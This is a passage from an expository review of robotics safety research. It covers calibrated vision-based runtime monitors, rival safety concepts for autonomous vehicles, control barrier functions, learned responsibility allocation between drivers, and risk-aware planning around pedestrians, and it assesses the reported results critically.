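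For a simulated car, the monitor scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on reaching and avoiding places, and it always got the order of two goals right. On three simulated robot-arm tasks it averaged 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the better of two existing methods. It beat that method at stacking blocks but did slightly worse on a pick-and-place task. On block sorting it scored only 0.593, though both existing methods scored lower.

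The team also used recordings of real robot arms. Across five multi-step tasks, the monitor averaged 0.813, while Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, averaged 0.390. The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the team used a small version of Qwen2-VL from 2024.

### Does the distance match the concept?

Two images can be close for the wrong reasons. Kapoor and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2025, asking what a distance of 0.1 between two images means and how to choose a threshold. The 2026 paper addresses the second question with conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets the threshold from labeled examples.

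For each of n labeled runs, the team finds the frames in which the concept is truly present and records the largest distance among them. This is the hardest frame to recognize. They sort these n distances and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and α is the acceptable failure rate. With 40 runs and α = 0.1, k is 37. In a new run of the same kind, the monitor then has at least a 90% chance of detecting every frame in which the concept is present.

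In the car test, calibration raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For the area the car had to avoid, recall fell from 0.94 to 0.92. This drop is compatible with the guarantee, which allows misses in up to a tenth of runs, but it means calibration is not always the more cautious choice. On the robot-arm tasks, calibration lowered the average F1 to 0.789, so the method no longer outperformed the best existing one.

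The guarantee does not limit false alarms. If the embeddings cannot separate a concept from its opposite, calibration can meet the guarantee by choosing a threshold so loose that almost everything counts as a match. An open gripper, for example, looks much the same before it picks up an object as after it releases one. In a test on 15 real recordings, the monitor detected every frame in which the gripper had released an object, but only 16.2% of its detections were correct. It agreed with the true labels in 16.3% of frames, so it must have reported a release nearly all the time.

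Kapoor and colleagues note that the monitor still got the order of grasp and release right in every recording. But each one contained a grasp followed by a release, so a monitor that constantly reports releases would also pass this test.

The danger of a false detection depends on the rule. If a robot must avoid fire, mistaking a red curtain for fire slows it down. If it must eventually find a victim, mistaking a coat for a person could end the search early. Calibration guards against missing the victim but not against such a false detection.

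Combining concepts weakens the guarantee further. If a rule involves two concepts and each has a 90% guarantee, the chance that both hold could be as low as 80%. Engineers could calibrate the score of the whole rule instead, but they would have to recalibrate whenever the rule changed. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) explains this problem for a similar monitor. A new building or different lighting could also invalidate the threshold, since the guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the labeled ones.

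Calibration therefore gives a principled way to choose the threshold, but it cannot ensure that the distance reflects the intended concept, because that depends on the network that produces the embeddings. Kapoor and colleagues list ETL's two main limitations as poor separation between concepts and the difficulty people have in interpreting what an embedding distance represents.

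## Who is responsible for avoiding a collision

The safety controller on X1 treated the other driver as an opponent, so the robot was solely responsible for avoiding a crash. Human drivers share that responsibility. For example, a merging driver waits for a gap, and drivers already on the highway do not brake for every car on the ramp. Since 2021, Leung and her coauthors have tried to express such expectations mathematically and to learn them from recordings of people.

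### Rival definitions of safety

Companies and academics have proposed several ways to decide whether a self-driving car is safe. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues call these "safety concepts" in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021). A safety concept takes a traffic situation and returns a number for how safe it is and the set of actions each road user may take.

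The team showed that HJ reachability can express many safety concepts as versions of one game. The designer chooses how the other driver reacts, which actions each car may take, and what counts as unsafe. The concepts below all measure safety by the gap between the cars, so they differ only in the first two choices.

| Safety concept | How the cars react | Available actions |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | The robot avoids a collision and the other car seeks one | Everything physically possible |
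| Forward reachable sets | Both cars seek a collision | Everything physically possible |
| Safety Force Field | Both cars seek a collision | Only maneuvers that end in a stop |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Neither car has a choice | One fixed deceleration |
| Constant motion | Neither car has a choice | Holding speed and steering |

In NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, each car has a set of maneuvers that bring it to a stop, and a state is unsafe if some pair of these maneuvers would make the cars collide. Modeling both cars as trying to collide is just a mathematical way to find such a pair. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, checks a single case in which both cars slow down at a fixed rate. It treats lengthwise and sideways motion separately, and a state is unsafe only if the cars would overlap in both directions.

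These choices matter when a car is driving beside the robot in the next lane. This state may count as unsafe in the worst-case game because the other driver could swerve, but the cars will not touch if both brake. A designer could also change how safety is measured, for example by scoring a head-on collision as worse than a glancing one.

Leung and colleagues suggested expressing responsibility through the actions available to each car. In a merging example, they gave the car already on the highway weaker steering and acceleration, since it should have to do less to avoid a crash. The merging car kept its full steering and acceleration but had a lower top speed. Under the resulting unsafe set, the merging car was responsible for leaving enough room when cutting in front of faster traffic. The team set these limits by hand and proposed learning them from data.

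They decline to say which safety concept is best. Three of the four worked at NVIDIA and the fourth, Bajcsy, was an intern there, so choosing one would have meant judging their own company's proposal.

### Learning what drivers consider reasonable

To learn limits from data, Leung and her coauthors turned to control barrier functions (CBFs). A CBF is a function b(x) that is non-negative in safe states, and it limits how fast a system may approach danger:

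db/dt ≥ −α(b)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. b may fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as b approaches zero, so b never becomes negative. The steeper α is, the faster a driver may approach and the later they may brake.

In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022), Leung, Veer and colleagues estimated α from the traffic-weaving recordings made in the driving simulator. Using only examples of safe driving, they looked for the tightest limit that the drivers' actions mostly satisfied. They then solved the worst-case game over two seconds, in which the other driver could try to cause a crash, but only through actions that left the robot some response within the learned limit.

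The unrestricted game labeled 10.92% of a grid of possible highway states unsafe. The learned concept reclassified about an eighth of those states as safe, mostly by ignoring unlikely swerves from neighboring lanes. A concept in which both cars brake hard reclassified slightly more, but it also labeled another 2.52% of the grid unsafe, even though the robot could have escaped a perfect opponent from those states, compared with 0.15% for the learned concept.

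The team also tested the concepts on recordings from the US 101 highway in Los Angeles. The recordings contain no collisions, so the team expected every moment to count as safe. The lowest safety score was 0.13 with the braking concept, −0.38 in the worst-case game and −0.37 with the learned concept, so learning made almost no difference in the tightest situations. Leung and colleagues consider the braking concept too optimistic, but recordings without collisions can reveal only false alarms, not missed dangers.

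### Dividing the work

The learned concept still makes the robot responsible for staying within the limit. Responsibility allocation divides this responsibility by specifying how much each party changes what it would otherwise do so that all stay safe.

As an illustration, suppose robots A and B approach head-on and each wants to move at 1 m/s. They are 3 m apart and must stay at least 1 m apart, so b = 2. If α(b) = 0.5b, the safety rule caps their closing speed at 1 m/s. They want to close at 2 m/s, so together they must give up 1 m/s:

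- With an equal split, each moves at 0.5 m/s.
- If A carries 80% of the slowing, A moves at 0.2 m/s and B at 0.8 m/s.
- If A assumes the worst, it expects B to keep moving at 1 m/s, so A has to stop.

If both robots assume the worst, both stop and neither gets past.

Leung has worked with two formulas for the split. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, give each party a separate limit. In the illustration it is

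v_i ≤ 0.5 − γ_i

where v_i is a robot's speed and γ_i is its extra responsibility. The 80% split has γ = 0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. The values must add up to at least zero, which ensures that the whole group is safe if everyone obeys their own limit.

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, instead put a price on changing one's plans. They choose everyone's actions together to minimize

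γ_A (u_A − u_A,des)² + γ_B (u_B − u_B,des)²

subject to the shared safety limit, where u is the action taken and u_des is the desired one. (The full version adds small terms that keep the calculation stable.) A high γ now means less responsibility, because it makes changing plans more costly. The 80% split has γ = 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B.

### Learning the split from traffic

Cosner and colleagues trained a neural network on the Boston Seaport part of nuScenes to estimate γ from a map image and the relative positions and speeds of two cars. Training penalized values that the recorded drivers would have violated, but otherwise pushed γ as high as possible, since a low value would permit almost anything. The network learned that a car behind is more responsible than the car in front, and that a car stopped at an intersection should not interfere with one already crossing.

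The team then used the learned split in a safety filter, a layer that changes a planned action only as much as safety requires. They took a driving model that imitates people, made it reckless by adding 1 m/s² of acceleration, and ran it through each of three filters in 120 simulated scenarios:

| | Worst case | Even split | Learned split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving that broke the rule | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |
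| Safety violations in simulation | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance score | 290.21 | 309.21 | 307.84 |

The learned split matched the worst-case filter on safety while covering about 6% more distance. But the safety percentages correspond to one of the 120 scenarios for each of those two methods and three for an even split, so the learned split's advantage over the even split is a difference of only two runs. The even split also fitted the recorded driving slightly better.

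Cosner and colleagues suggest that the same numbers could help investigators analyze crashes, and they give two examples. In the first, a car hit another from behind at an intersection, and they blamed the rear driver. In the second, a car turned onto a road in front of an oncoming car, which kept accelerating. They concluded that the oncoming driver was "ultimately culpable", although many people would blame the driver who turned. They acknowledge that their reading is subjective.

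Remy and colleagues returned to the traffic-weaving recordings. Their method searches for the values of γ that best reproduce what the drivers did, but it requires knowing what each driver wanted to do. The recordings don't include that, so the team wrote simple rules for it, such as steering more sharply toward the other lane as the road runs out. If a driver slowed down for some other reason, the method could wrongly count this as yielding.

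When the team trained on cases in which a faster car overtook a slower one, the model gave the faster car less responsibility. When they trained on cars that started side by side at the same speed, it always predicted an equal split, because sometimes one driver yielded and sometimes the other.

Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) addressed this in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* by predicting a probability distribution over splits of responsibility. They used a conditional variational autoencoder, the same type of network as in the traffic-weaving planner. In an artificial test with two equally likely splits, the network recovered both.

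They then used five minutes of drone recordings of one intersection from the INTERACTION dataset, which gave about 30,000 data points. The model considered up to six cars and three seconds of history, and the team assumed that every driver wanted to reach 10 m/s. No one can observe the true responsibilities, so the team tested the model's estimates by using them to predict where the cars would be over the next second. They counted a prediction as a miss if its largest error was more than one meter.

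The version of the responsibility model they studied most closely had an average error of 0.209 m and a miss rate of 8.83%. Assuming that drivers simply did what they wanted raised these to 0.406 m and 49.3%. A similar network that predicted the drivers' actions directly did better than either, at 0.140 m and 1.27%, so the responsibility model is less accurate but helps explain what the drivers did.

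That explanation is hard to check. Most of the cars held a steady speed, and two other versions of the model learned to give everyone equal responsibility in every situation. Both had a lower average error than the team's preferred version, though they missed more often. The main evidence that the preferred version learned something meaningful is one example with three cars, in which it gave more responsibility to those that arrived later.

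### When people break the norm

A robot that learns norms from people may also learn their bad habits. The 2024 model, when trained on all the weaving data, gave the faster car less responsibility because faster cars usually went first. A robot that followed this norm would tend to give way to speeding drivers. Removing crashes from the training data does not solve the problem, since drivers can tailgate without hitting anyone.

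The robot is also in danger if someone behaves worse than the norm predicts. In the illustration, if A slows to 0.2 m/s but B keeps moving at 1 m/s, the robots approach each other at 1.2 m/s and break the safety rule, even though A has done its full share. Leung and colleagues concede that the assurances of their learned concept would not hold in such a case. They suggest adding a separate detector for unusual behavior, but it would have to recognize the danger early enough for the robot to escape.

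Worst-case assumptions also have serious drawbacks. In Cosner and colleagues' data, ordinary human driving broke the worst-case rule 44% of the time, so a car that obeyed it would often behave very differently from the drivers around it. A car using the worst-case filter also spent nearly three times as long off the road as one using the learned filter, so extreme caution toward other cars can create new hazards.

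This is a good argument against using the worst case as the everyday rule, but it doesn't show that learned norms are safe enough. The simulated traffic in the 120 scenarios imitated ordinary drivers, so the test is weak evidence of safety around drunk, distracted or aggressive ones. A sensible compromise would be to plan with learned norms and keep a worst-case check for emergencies, as on X1. But it is hard to decide when an emergency begins, because X1's check could also react to a car that was merely driving off-center in its lane.

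### Robots among pedestrians

Pedestrians also share the work of avoiding one another, and they often show early which way they intend to go. In *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, Geldenbott and Leung (2024) designed a robot planner that does both. A "markup factor" rewards the robot for acting early and making its intentions clear, and an "inconvenience budget" keeps the division of work fair. They compared the planner with established methods and ran it in real time with people in a simulation. According to a CTRL project poster, the underlying belief is that if a robot moves aside early, people will understand it better and the encounter will be safer.

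People may still do something unexpected. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety margin to the CBF limit, and the margin depends on how predictable people are. Conformal risk control is in the same family as the calibration used for ETL, but it limits the average size of errors instead of how often they occur.

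Let B be the amount by which a robot's action satisfies the CBF limit, given what the people actually do, and B̂ the robot's prediction of B. The robot may choose only actions for which B̂ ≥ λ, where λ is the margin. The team simulated many encounters and looked for the smallest λ that kept the average of

max(0, |B − B̂| − λ)

below 0.01, after a statistical correction. A small neural network then learned to predict the right margin from the current situation, so the robot can be more cautious when people are hard to predict.

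In 500 simulated crowd trials, the robot with the adaptive margin collided 3.0% of the time and reached its goal 84.8% of the time. With an ordinary CBF filter that ignored uncertainty, it collided in 38.8% of trials. A fixed margin reduced collisions to 10.2%, but the robot then reached its goal only 31.6% of the time. The adaptive margin was the best compromise, although a 3% collision rate would be unacceptable in a real crowd. The model of human behavior came from recordings of pedestrians with no robot present, so it could not capture how people respond to one.

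The method's probability guarantee covers only the next time step, a tenth of a second in the head-on tests, and assumes that the robot is safe at the start of that step. It also assumes that prediction errors are bounded and includes a term for changes in the data over time. The team expects this term to be small but did not calculate it. Even if each step were 99% safe, a run of 80 independent steps would have a 55% chance of at least one violation.

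The published algorithm also uses only λ, while the proof adds a second margin of at least 0.01 divided by the permitted probability of failure. For 99% safety, this margin would be at least 1. The paper sets γ = 0.99 for its 99% target, but in the proof γ is the probability of failure, so this setting guarantees only 1% safety. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot missed its 99% target, which they attribute to errors in the network that predicts λ. The low collision rate is therefore an experimental result and does not follow from the guarantee.

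### What Leung means by safety

Leung has discussed the definition of safety in several talks, including one in 2023 titled "What does it mean to be safe for human-robot interactions?", according to her University of Washington news page. In her March 2026 interview with IEEE RAS, she said that geometry can identify a collision, but safe behavior also "depends on context, social norms, and personal preferences". She told Sprague in 2025 that helping people feel confident in robots' safety requires better ways of communicating about it as well as better technology.

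Leung's CAREER project studies the "safety landscape", her term for how context, past interaction and social norms affect people's sense of safety. Her team plans to collect data on how people behave when an encounter is close to becoming unsafe. They also want to build models that regulators and the public can understand, and controllers that account for how a robot affects the safety of others. Leung hopes to use the results to evaluate unfamiliar situations and to generate difficult cases for training and testing.

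The project includes trials at Harborview Medical Center, where robots would have to move around patients, staff and equipment. In August 2025, Sprague described these trials as planned. They do not appear in the headlines on CTRL's news page through June 2026, so they may not have begun.

Leung appears to have made no public statements about advanced AI or its regulation, and the public record concerns robots and vehicles.
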